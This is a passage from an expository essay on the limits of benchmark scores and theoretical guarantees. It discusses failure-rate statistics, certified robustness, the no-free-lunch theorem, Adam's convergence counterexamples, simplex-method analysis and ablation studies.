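That question stayed open until November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's AI model Claude (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it with the proof checker Lean (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

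The two claims are closely related. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every exponent above 1/2, $|M(x)|$ eventually stays below $x$ raised to that exponent. If the hypothesis is true, $|M(x)|$ stays below $x^{0.501}$ for all sufficiently large $x$, even though it exceeds $x^{0.5}$ infinitely often. At $10^{16}$ the two limits differ by only about 4%, and $M(x)$ is far below both, so Hurst's table could not have shown which limit holds in the long run.

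Statistics could not have helped much either, because the computed values were the smallest ones, which are the easiest to reach, and it is impossible to pick a whole number at random with every number equally likely.

### How rare a failure can a test rule out?

A benchmark can usually draw its examples at random from some distribution. Its score then gives a statistical bound on how often a model fails on that distribution, but it can't show that the model never fails.

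Suppose that a model fails on each case with probability $p$, and that the cases are independent. The probability of getting through $n$ cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

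$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a method has no failures in n trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the rate were higher than this, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons when there are more than 30 patients, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon with no serious complications in 100 operations can rule out rates above about 3%, but can't rule out a rate of 2%.

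After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. This is much tighter than the 1.4 percentage point margin from Hoeffding's inequality for the same number of examples, because Hoeffding's inequality also has to cover error rates near 50%. But 3 in 10,000 is still a high rate for a widely used system. A model used a million times a day could fail 300 times a day and still have had a 5% chance of passing every trial. One failure in the test raises the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000.

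Testing cannot practically demonstrate much lower failure rates. Aircraft designers often need the chance of a catastrophic failure to be no more than one in a billion per hour, and the rule of three requires about three billion failure-free hours to support that. One copy of the system would have to run for roughly 340,000 years, or a thousand copies for 340 years each. Fixing a fault along the way would change the program, so strictly speaking the count would start again.

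*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that nobody can establish such rates statistically. It also considers two ways around the problem. One is to fit a curve to the declining number of failures as programmers remove faults, but the paper finds that such models still need far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program. Testing each version to a failure rate of one in 10,000 runs is feasible, and if two versions each fail at that rate and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in 100 million runs.

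The two versions may not fail independently, because two teams can easily make the same mistake on the same awkward input. Both versions might then fail together once in 10,000 runs. To show by testing that joint failures are as rare as one in 100 million, engineers would need about 300 million runs in which the versions never fail together, which is the testing they had hoped to avoid. Butler and Finelli concluded that the impossibility applies to fault-tolerant software as well as ordinary software.

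Testing can support more modest claims, perhaps down to one failure in 10,000 demands, if the test cases occur with the same frequencies as in real operation. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified are relatively modest. Aircraft software may still achieve a rate of no more than one failure in a billion hours, but confidence in that rate has to come partly from something other than test results, such as analysis of the design.

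### Surviving a list of attacks

A failure rate on random cases also doesn't measure how well a method holds up when somebody is searching for cases that fail. A neural network can change its answer when a picture is altered too slightly for people to notice, and an attacker can search for such an alteration. Evaluators often measure robustness by trying a fixed list of changes, such as blur, noise and the output of known attack programs, and counting the pictures for which the answer stays the same under all of them. Certified robustness is a proof, for a given picture, that no change within a given radius alters the answer. The radius is usually a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

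Testing every small change to an image is impossible even for an MNIST digit. If each of its 784 pixels can stay the same or become one grey level lighter or darker, there are $3^{784}$ combinations, or about $10^{374}$.

For a linear classifier, though, a proof takes one line. The classifier computes $w \cdot x + b$ from the picture $x$ and gives one answer if the result is positive and another if it is negative. Suppose the result is 2 and $w$ has length 4. A change to the picture of length $r$ can lower the result by at most $4r$, so no change shorter than 0.5 can alter the answer. A change slightly longer than 0.5, in the direction opposite to $w$, will alter it.

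Suppose an evaluator tests this classifier with random changes of length 1, twice the length an attacker needs to flip the answer. In 784 dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to $w$, so a typical change moves the result by only about 0.14. The chance that a random change flips the answer is less than one in $10^{40}$, so the classifier would almost certainly get a perfect score, no matter how many tests the evaluator had time to run.

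Real attack programs search much better than this, but they can still miss harmful changes. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences against such attacks. They designed attacks for each defence and defeated six completely and one partly. Several of the defences had mainly made harmful changes harder for the usual attack programs to find, without removing them.

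### Randomised smoothing

Proofs are much harder for large neural networks than for a linear classifier. Randomised smoothing gets around this by wrapping the network in a simpler procedure. To classify a picture, it adds random Gaussian noise to many copies, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the best possible guarantee of this type. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the network gives the leading answer with probability $p > 1/2$, then no change shorter than

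$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a probability of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16.

The proof works because moving a picture by a distance $d$ also moves its cloud of noisy copies by $d$. When $d$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the leading answer can't lose many copies. In the worst case, all the copies with other answers lie beyond a flat boundary, and the picture moves straight towards it. Even then the leading answer keeps a probability of

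$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above one half exactly when $d$ is less than $R$. The network's internal workings don't enter into the argument at all, so it covers networks of any size.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a real network, so the procedure estimates it from samples. Suppose 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer. The calculation behind the rule of three, with 99.9% confidence instead of 95%, then limits the share of other answers to 6.9 in 100,000. With $\sigma = 0.5$, this certifies a radius of about 1.9. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to about 2.2. Because $p$ is estimated, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, here one in a thousand, which the evaluator can choose in advance.

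Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported that their classifier labelled 49% of ImageNet test pictures correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. This radius is small, since a change of 0.5 spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels moves each colour value by about a third of one of its 256 levels. The 49% is also an ordinary test score estimated from 500 pictures, so it has a margin of error of up to six points and depends on where the pictures came from.

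A certificate also has limits. It guarantees that the label stays the same but not that it is correct, so a cow misclassified as a camel can have a large certified radius. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, and a tiny change to the image may still change the original network's label. Euclidean distance is also a poor measure of what people consider a small change. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left or replacing grass with sand usually changes it by far more than 0.5. Testing a fixed list of blurs, shifts and backgrounds covers some of these changes but proves nothing about the ones in between.

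### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Some people go further and argue that theory rules out any general conclusion from benchmarks. They usually have in mind the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. In a simple version, there is a finite set $X$ of possible inputs, and each has the label 0 or 1. A method learns the correct labels of some inputs and then predicts the rest. Let $E_A(f)$ be the error rate of method $A$ on the inputs outside the training set when the correct labeling is $f$. Then for every method and every choice of training inputs,

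$$\frac{1}{2^{|X|}} \sum_{f} E_A(f) = \frac{1}{2},$$

where the sum runs over all $2^{|X|}$ possible labelings. On average, every method does exactly as well as tossing a coin.

To prove it, we can pick any unseen input and pair the labelings that differ only on that input. The method gets the same training data under both labelings in a pair, so it makes the same prediction, which is right under one and wrong under the other. For example, with eight inputs and five of them in the training set, there are eight ways to label the other three. Across those eight labelings, a sensible method makes 12 mistakes in total, and so does one that always predicts the opposite. The proof of the impossibility theorem for shifted data uses the same pairing argument.

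Therefore, no benchmark can show that one method is better than another on all possible problems. Any advantage on some labelings comes with an equal total disadvantage on others, so a ranking always depends on which problems the benchmark represents.

The theorem does not show that rankings on real problems are arbitrary, because it gives equal weight to every labeling, and the overwhelming majority of labelings have no pattern. If real labelings were drawn uniformly at random, with two possible answers per example, a model's chance of getting at least 90% of 10,000 unseen examples right would be below $e^{-3200}$. Models regularly reach such scores on honest two-answer tests, so the labels people care about clearly come from a much more orderly source. The theorem does not establish how orderly that source is, or whether next year's problems will come from it too.

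### Isn't a score already backed by a theorem?

A score with a Hoeffding margin might seem mathematically rigorous already, because Hoeffding's inequality is a theorem that holds for every distribution and every model fixed in advance. This is a good objection to drawing a sharp line between scores and proofs.

The inequality is rigorous, but it concerns the sampling procedure. At most 5% of the test sets that a referee might draw would give a score outside the 95% margin. The referee can't tell from the inequality whether the test set actually drawn is among that misleading 5%. The expected error is also an average, so even a referee who knew it exactly wouldn't know which cases go wrong or how badly.

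The theorem's assumptions, that the test examples are drawn independently and that the model does not depend on them, are a bigger problem in practice. Mathematics cannot establish whether they hold, because that depends on how people collected the data and trained the model. For example, OpenAI found that its models had memorized SWE-bench answers, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applied to their scores.

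In randomised smoothing, the tester controls the sampling by generating the noise, so the draws are independent by design, to the extent that a computer's random numbers are. A second theorem then turns the sampled answers into a statement about every change to the input within the radius.

Testing whether a large number is prime is an even better case. The Miller–Rabin test picks a random smaller number, called a base, and uses it in a short calculation that can show the large number is composite (not prime). Michael Rabin proved that for every odd composite number above 9, at least three quarters of the possible bases will show this. A composite number therefore has less than one chance in a billion of passing the test with 15 random bases, since $4^{15}$ is just over a billion. An aircraft engineer needs three billion hours of testing without a failure for a comparable figure, because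 no theorem guarantees that faulty software fails a fixed share of its tests. Image classifiers and language models have no such theorem either.

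## What did theory find in methods that were already winning?

People often adopt a method for its results years before anyone has a correct theorem about it. Adam, the usual algorithm for training neural networks, spread this way. So did the simplex method, which businesses have used since the late 1940s to solve planning problems. Theorists later proved that each can fail badly on certain problems. Most users kept using them, and further theorems have explained part of their success.

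### Adam's update rule

Adam updates each parameter as AdamW does, but without the weight decay. If $g_t$ is the gradient at training step $t$, computed from a small batch of examples, the running averages of the gradients and of their squares are

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}).$$

Adam then changes the parameter by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

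The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, which lie between 0 and 1, control how slowly old gradients fade. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) recommended $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so $m$ reflects roughly the last ten gradients and $v$ roughly the last thousand. The full algorithm also corrects both averages for starting at zero, which matters only early in training.

Because Adam divides by $\sqrt{v_t}$, its steps would be practically the same if every gradient were 100 times as large, so a user can choose the learning rate $\eta$ without knowing how large the gradients will be.

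Kingma and Ba tuned Adam and its rivals over a dense grid of settings. On MNIST, a linear model learned about as fast with Adam as with gradient descent with momentum. On film reviews, where most words are missing from most reviews, Adam kept up with AdaGrad, a method suited to such data, while gradient descent fell far behind. Kingma and Ba also published a convergence theorem, but noted that it covered only convex (bowl-shaped) losses. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the case for training them with Adam was empirical from the start.

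The theorem was about regret. Suppose that at each step an algorithm picks a value $x_t$ and only then learns the loss function $f_t$. Its regret after $T$ steps is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x),$$

the extra loss compared with the best single value in hindsight. According to the theorem, Adam's average regret $R_T/T$ shrinks to zero.

### A counterexample with one parameter

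*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first published in 2018) proved that Adam's convergence theorem is false. In its counterexample, $x$ must stay between −1 and 1, and the loss is $Cx$ on every third step and $-x$ on the other two, with $C$ above 2. The losses over three steps add up to $(C-2)x$, which is lowest at $x = -1$. With $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2)$, Adam moves to +1, the worst value.

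The case $C = 3$, which makes $\beta_2 = 0.1$, shows how this happens. Plain gradient descent would move 3 units left and then 1 unit right twice, a net 1 unit in the correct direction. The table gives the moves of Adam and AMSGrad, a repaired version of Adam, as multiples of the learning rate, once the averages have settled into a cycle.

| Gradient | Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.1$ | Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | AMSGrad, $\beta_2 = 0.1$ |
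|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.05 left | 1.57 left | 1.05 left |
| −1 | 0.76 right | 0.52 right | 0.35 right |
| −1 | 0.97 right | 0.52 right | 0.35 right |
| Net move | 0.68 right | 0.52 left | 0.35 left |

With $\beta_2 = 0.1$, the large gradient immediately raises $v$ to 8.2, so Adam divides the gradient of 3 by almost 3. By the next step $v$ has fallen to 1.7, and the two small gradients produce steps nearly as long as the large one did, so together they move Adam in the wrong direction overall. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v$ hardly changes during the cycle, and Adam moves in the right direction overall.

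The failure also occurs with a more typical value of $\beta_2$. Reddi and colleagues ran Adam with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$ on a loss of $1010x$ once every 101 steps and $-10x$ otherwise, and it again went to +1. It did the same when the large gradient arrived at random, with probability 0.01. They proved that for any fixed pair of settings with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, Adam fails on some problem of this kind. In their construction, the longer Adam's memory is, the rarer and larger the decisive gradient has to be.

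### The faulty proof and its repair

The original proof tracks the squared distance between $x_t$ and the best value $x^*$. At one point it has to bound the sum

$$\sum_t (x_t - x^*)^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{v_t}}{\eta_t} - \frac{\sqrt{v_{t-1}}}{\eta_{t-1}}\right),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. If no bracket is negative, one can replace every squared distance by its largest possible value. Neighbouring terms then cancel, and only a simple final term is left. But a bracket is negative whenever the effective learning rate $\eta_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ rises, and in the example it more than doubles right after each large gradient. Replacing the distance by its maximum makes a negative term even lower, so the result is no longer an upper bound.

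AMSGrad removes the problem by dividing by the square root of the largest $v$ so far,

$$\hat v_t = \max(\hat v_{t-1}, v_t),$$

so the effective learning rate can never rise. In the example, the small gradients now produce steps a third as long as the large one, and the net move is to the left. Reddi and colleagues proved that AMSGrad's average regret goes to zero on convex problems. In what they called a preliminary study, it also reached lower training and test losses than Adam, both with a linear model on MNIST and with a small network on CIFAR-10.

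Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that the AMSGrad proof contained an error also present in the original proof for Adam. Both proofs let $\beta_1$ shrink over time, but then replace it with its starting value in an inequality that holds only if a certain quantity is never negative. Tran and Le worked through the start of the 101-step example and found that this quantity was negative at the second step. Twelve days after they posted their paper, Reddi and colleagues posted a corrected proof, in which the bound changed only by a constant factor.

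### Why most people kept Adam

The language models BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were all trained using Adam or AdamW with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2$ of 0.999 or 0.95. These settings satisfy $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, so the theorem of Reddi and colleagues applies to them, yet the models trained well. According to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026), Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad despite having weaker guarantees. One likely reason is that Adam already worked for most people. AMSGrad's repair may also have a drawback. It permanently keeps its largest $v$, so one unusual batch early in training could shorten every later step.

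Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explain the mismatch by the order in which one chooses the problem and the settings. Reddi and colleagues fixed the settings and then constructed a problem to defeat them. A practitioner has a problem and then tunes the settings. Roughly, the two results are:

- For every choice of settings, there is a problem on which Adam fails.
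- For every problem, there are settings with which Adam converges.

Both can be true, because each problem can have a setting of Adam's parameters that works even though no single setting works for every problem. In the three-step example with $C = 3$ and $\beta_1 = 0$, Adam moves to the worst point when $\beta_2$ is below about 0.47 and to the best point when it is above.

Zhang and colleagues proved their positive result for training data divided into $n$ batches. They assumed that gradients change smoothly and that single-batch gradients are not too large compared with the overall gradient. If $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$ and $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1, Adam approaches a critical point, where the overall gradient is zero. If the single-batch gradients are not all zero there, Adam gets only near such a point, but nearer as $\beta_2$ approaches 1. A critical point need not be the best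 solution, so this guarantee is weaker than the one Kingma and Ba claimed, but unlike theirs it covers non-convex losses.

The theorem also suggests tuning Adam by raising $\beta_2$ as batches get smaller, because smaller batches are more numerous and the required $\beta_2$ rises with their number. Published experiments support this. For a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best $\beta_2$ was 0.999 with batches of 64 or 128, 0.99 with batches of 512, and 0.95 with batches of 2,048 or more. Zhang and colleagues, in their own tests of 2,500 combinations of settings on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, found low training loss for almost every $\beta_1$ when $\beta_2$ was large, and about 1.4 times the error in a region where both were small.

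The theorem, however, is of little use for choosing an actual value of $\beta_2$. It requires $1 - \beta_2$ to be at most on the order of $1/n^5$. With 1,000 batches, that is a constant times $10^{-15}$, whereas language-model developers use 0.05. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the fifth power is necessary, and the experiments suggest that it is far too strict. The advice to increase $\beta_2$ is therefore better supported than the specific threshold.

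Heilman and Mohanty extended the negative result in July 2026. They proved that for every fixed $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ below 1, Adam fails on a three-step cycle with slopes of $2+\delta$, −1 and −1, if $\delta$ is small enough. This failure doesn't require a rare, enormous gradient. AdamW and Muon fail on the same cycle, and Adam also fails on a random version of it. Heilman and Mohanty also found that Zhang and colleagues' proof that Adam can diverge seems not to cover all the settings it should, and they suggest a simpler example that should fill the gaps.

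Their theorem is more general than the earlier one, but the failures it describes can be very small. With Adam's default settings, their formulas give a $\delta$ below about 0.00005. The average regret per step is $2\delta/3$, or less than 0.00004, in a problem whose ordinary slope is 1. Adam's average regret in the 101-step example is about 500 times as large, relative to that example's ordinary slope. A person training a network has more reason to worry about rare, large gradients than about this cycle.

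### The simplex method and Klee and Minty's cubes

Linear programming means choosing numbers that maximise a weighted sum within linear limits, called constraints. A bakery might use it to decide how many loaves and cakes to make from a fixed supply of flour and oven time. The task is to maximise $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax \le b$, where $x$ lists the $d$ unknown quantities and each row of $A$ and $b$ gives one of the $n$ constraints.

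With two unknowns, the allowed points usually form a polygon, and one of its corners is a best solution. With more unknowns, the shape is a polyhedron in $d$ dimensions. The simplex method starts at a corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. A pivot rule decides which edge to take when several lead to improvement. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that, in practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the dimensions of the problem.

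In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed that it can also grow exponentially. One version of their example is to maximise $x_d$ subject to

$$0 \le x_1 \le 1, \qquad \varepsilon x_{j-1} \le x_j \le 1 - \varepsilon x_{j-1} \quad (j = 2, \dots, d),$$

with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/2. The allowed region is a slightly squashed cube. For $d = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, its corners are (0, 0), (1, ¼), (1, ¾) and (0, 1). An edge leads directly from the first corner to the last, which is the best. But a pivot rule that prefers to change $x_1$ takes the corners in the order listed, because $x_2$ rises a little each time, and needs three steps.

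The three-dimensional version has a copy of this shape as its floor and another as its ceiling. The method visits all four corners of the floor, goes up one edge, and then visits the corners of the ceiling in reverse order, which makes seven steps. Each extra dimension doubles the number of steps and adds one, so $d$ dimensions take $2^d - 1$ steps. With 50 dimensions, a computer taking a million steps a second would need about 36 years.

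Researchers have since found similar constructions for almost every major pivot rule. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method always solves linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but the method was slow in practice. Interior-point methods, which cut through the middle of the polyhedron, arrived in the 1980s. They run in polynomial time and are also fast in practice, and they are now serious competitors to the simplex method, which remains standard in linear-programming software.

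### Adding a little noise

Theorists next tried averages. In the 1970s and 1980s they proved that the simplex method is fast on typical random programs, but real programs have structure that random ones lack. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two approaches. If $T(x)$ is the running time on input $x$, worst-case analysis studies $\max_x T(x)$. Smoothed analysis studies

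$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_g\big[T(x + \sigma g)\big],$$

where $g$ is random Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. An adversary still picks the program, but then small random changes alter every number in its constraints. A low value means that a bad input becomes easy, on average, after a slight disturbance, which suggests that such inputs depend on very exact coincidences.

Spielman and Teng proved that one version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed running time. Their proof uses a pivot rule that projects the polyhedron onto a plane and follows the outline of its shadow. The method then takes at most as many steps as the shadow has corners, and the random noise that smoothed analysis adds to the input keeps that number down.

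Later work has greatly reduced the bound. The last column of the table gives its size for a program with 100 unknowns and 1,000 constraints when $\sigma = 0.01$, ignoring constant factors and smaller terms.

| Result | Bound on the number of steps | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng | $\sigma^{-30} d^{55} n^{86}$ | $10^{428}$ |
| Huiberts, Lee and Zhang (2023) | $\sigma^{-3/2} d^{13/4} (\log n)^{7/4}$ | $10^{11}$ |
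| Bach and Huiberts | $\sigma^{-1/2} d^{11/4} (\log n)^{7/4}$ | $10^{8}$ |

Each corner of this polyhedron is where 100 of the 1,000 constraints meet, so there are at most about $10^{140}$ corners. The first bound is far larger than that, so it is uninformative for a program of this size, but it mattered because it proved that the growth is polynomial. The newest bound is far smaller, but still much larger than the few hundred or thousand steps expected from roughly proportional growth.

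Bach and Huiberts got the improvement partly by choosing the plane of the shadow at random, so the proof no longer needs the noise to prevent an awkward projection. They also proved that no simplex method can have a better dependence on noise than $\sigma^{-1/2}$, apart from logarithmic factors. That proof uses about $(4/\sigma)^d$ constraints, which would be $10^{260}$ in the example, so a better bound might still be possible for realistic programs.

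### Is the explanation right?

Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that a correct theorem can still be an incomplete explanation. In most real linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries in the constraint matrix are non-zero. Smoothed analysis adds noise to every entry, so the programs it covers are never this sparse. Restricting the noise to the non-zero entries doesn't give a theorem that holds for every pivot rule. With one common rule, the simplex method still takes exponentially many steps on Klee and Minty's cube when $\varepsilon$ is 1/4 and small noise is added to each non-zero number.

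Software manuals also advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible because rounding tends to make solvers perform worse, whereas smoothed analysis gives stronger guarantees when there is more noise. The numbers in a real linear program may also depend on each other in ways that independent noise destroys. In the test problem PILOT4, random changes of 0.1% to the entries of one constraint make the original solution violate that constraint by an average of 150% of its required value.

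Bach and colleagues propose basing the theory's assumptions on the software. They read textbooks, manuals and source code, interviewed developers, and chose their assumptions before attempting a proof. Real solvers scale their inputs, accept tiny violations of the constraints, and sometimes shift the constraints' limits slightly. Under assumptions based on these practices, Bach and colleagues proved that a simplex method takes polynomial time on average. This seems a better explanation because the software really adds the noise. It also suggests that the method is fast partly because of implementation details that theorists had left out.

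### Do theorems judge better than scores?

Ranking methods by their theoretical guarantees would have put AMSGrad above Adam and the ellipsoid method above simplex. Hooker (1993), in *Needed*, had already complained about this kind of mismatch between theory and practice. He argued that worst-case results describe cases that seldom occur, and that average-case results usually assume an unrealistic distribution of problems. Both kinds of result tend to cover only the simplest version of an algorithm, without the tricks that make commercial software fast.

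Hooker uses the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, to show that a theorem about a problem's difficulty may not establish how hard the problem typically is. The problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a huge family of other apparently hard problems. But the standard proof uses only a small set of very special cases. Adding those cases to all the easy problems would create a class that is also NP-complete, and nobody would call that class typically hard. In Hooker's view, people regard the travelling salesman problem as hard largely because they have found it hard in practice.

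He was no more satisfied with benchmarks, since critics can always object that the chosen problems are unrepresentative. He recommended varying one or more characteristics of the problems and measuring how the algorithm's performance depends on them. The batch-size experiments with Adam did this, and they gave practitioners specific values of $\beta_2$, which the theorem could not provide.

Generalisation bounds for neural networks are another case where theory can be correct and of little practical help. Such a bound limits a model's expected error using its error on the training data, without a test set. Hoeffding's inequality provides a simple one if it covers every network that training could have produced. LeNet-5, the digit reader from the old MNIST leaderboard, has about 60,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, they allow $k = 2^{1{,}920{,}000}$ different networks. With 60,000 training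 pictures, the margin that covers them all is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1{,}330{,}846}{120{,}000}} \approx 3.33,$$

or 333 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound rules out nothing. To bring the margin down to one point, this calculation would need about 6.7 billion pictures. A test on 10,000 new pictures gives a margin of 1.4 points for a single finished network, using the same inequality.

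Better mathematics can tighten the bound, but only if it uses more than the network's size and training error. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio, Hardt, Recht and Oriol Vinyals trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels. The networks learned the training labels perfectly, but would be wrong about 90% of the time on new pictures with random labels. A bound that depends only on the network's design, the number of examples and the training error cannot rule out such a high error rate, even when the labels are real. Researchers have since found bounds that use more information about the trained network. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proved a limit of about 16% on the error of a small network on a simplified version of MNIST, when its actual test error was about 3%. That limit is informative, but a test set would still give a better estimate of the network's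 accuracy.

Theory predicts little here, even though a neural network is itself a mathematical object. Nguyen points out that every detail of the network is available in principle, so theorists don't have to worry, as physicists do, that their equations misdescribe the object. Prediction is hard because networks have an enormous number of parameters and layers of nonlinear functions, and real data is messy. Theorists therefore make simplifying assumptions, and their theorems are informative only to the extent that those assumptions resemble the user's case.

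### What a failure in theory shows

A theorem can be true even if its proof contains a mistake. Tran and Le found a mistake in the proof of AMSGrad's guarantee, but the guarantee still held with a different constant. Showing that Adam's original guarantee was false required a counterexample.

A counterexample proves that a method is not reliable on every problem in some class, however good its scores are. Adam's success on MNIST and on large language models is no evidence against the three-step cycle, because those are different problems. Users can also learn from the counterexample what to look for. If a few rare batches carry most of the useful information, as they might when some categories have very few examples, Adam may give them too little weight. The user then has a reason to try a larger $\beta_2$, larger batches or AMSGrad, which Adam's first place on a leaderboard would not have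 provided.

A counterexample doesn't show how often such problems occur or how much harm they do. Klee and Minty's cubes require exponentially many steps but hardly ever turn up in business planning, and Heilman and Mohanty's cycle does Adam almost no harm at its default settings. Only measurements on the problems people actually have can answer those questions. Until someone has made them, a proof that a widely used method can fail is a good reason to investigate the method, but only weak grounds for abandoning it.

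The risk also depends on who chooses the problems. A delivery company that solves its own linear programs every night has little reason to worry about Klee and Minty's cubes, but a malicious user could submit one to a public website that solves programs for anyone who uploads them. The website's owner would be wise to set a time limit or keep an interior-point method as a backup, even if the simplex method had been the fastest on every benchmark.

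## Why does a score not say why a method works?

A delivery company can decide which of two linear-programming packages to buy by timing them on its own routes. The timings don't show what makes the winner faster, which a programmer would need to know to write a faster package. *Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) compares most experiments on algorithms to track meets. An investigator builds a new idea into a program and races it against established ones, and the result is usually published only if the new program wins. Hooker argues that these races show which algorithm is faster but not why.

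Hooker's reasoning applies to leaderboards almost unchanged. Competitors put every clever device they can think of into their entries, so any two entries differ in many ways at once. Each entry is run as a whole and gets one score, which depends on all the devices together. Several explanations of which devices mattered are therefore consistent with the same score, and the score can't show which explanation is right. Comparisons with commercial software are even less informative, because the vendor usually keeps some of the devices secret. Hooker thought they had practically no scientific value. He also thought that developers do their most informative experiments early on, in quick trial runs to settle design choices, and then publish only the competitive comparison.

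### A gain of 4.5 points

Suppose a paper introduces a new component for an image classifier. Its authors also tune the learning rate more carefully than anyone had tuned it for the old system. The old system scores 80.0% and the new one 84.5%, so the paper reports a gain of 4.5 points. Here are four sets of results that would all lead to that report:

| What causes the gain | Neither change | Component only | Tuning only | Both changes |
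|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly tuning | 80.0 | 80.5 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| Mostly the component | 80.0 | 84.0 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| Either one is enough | 80.0 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Only the combination works | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 84.5 |

The leaderboard shows only the "neither" and "both" columns, which are the same in every row. If tuning causes most of the gain, the component adds 0.5 points with or without tuning. Another team that adds the component to a well-tuned system expecting 4.5 points will then gain only 0.5.

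This has happened with network designs as well as with the optimisers that were compared with a badly tuned AdamW. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe a series of papers that credited their improvements to complex new network designs. When Melis and colleagues then tuned the old and new designs equally well, the plain LSTM, a network design that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best.

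### What an ablation adds

An ablation provides the scores for the missing columns. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes three common designs: removing one part at a time from the full system, adding one part at a time to the baseline, or swapping a part for a simpler standard one. If tuning causes most of the gain, removing the component from the full system lowers the score from 84.5 to 84.0, and adding it to the baseline raises the score from 80.0 to 80.5. Both designs correctly measure the component's contribution as half a point.

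Removing parts of a method one at a time to measure their effects is misleading when the parts interact. If either of two changes alone produces the full 4.5-point gain, removing just one leaves the score unchanged, so neither seems to matter. If only the combination works, removing either one loses all 4.5 points, and a reader who adds up the two losses will credit the parts with 9 points. In that case, adding the parts one at a time attributes the whole gain to whichever part the researchers added last.

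*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) uses a formula that detects both problems. If $Y(S)$ is the score after removing the parts in $S$, the interaction between parts $A$ and $B$ is

$$Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A,B\}) - Y(\varnothing).$$

This equals the loss from removing $A$ when $B$ is already gone, minus the loss from removing $A$ when $B$ is still there. It is zero in the first two rows of the table. If either change alone is enough, it is 84.5 + 84.5 − 80.0 − 84.5 = 4.5. A positive value means that each change can substitute for the other. If only the combination works, it is −4.5.

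The paper applies the formula to GPT-2 small, an early language model, completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 32. When the researchers disable MLP1 or MLP3, two of the model's processing blocks, the block between them, MLP2, partly compensates. Disabling MLP1 alone therefore understates its importance.

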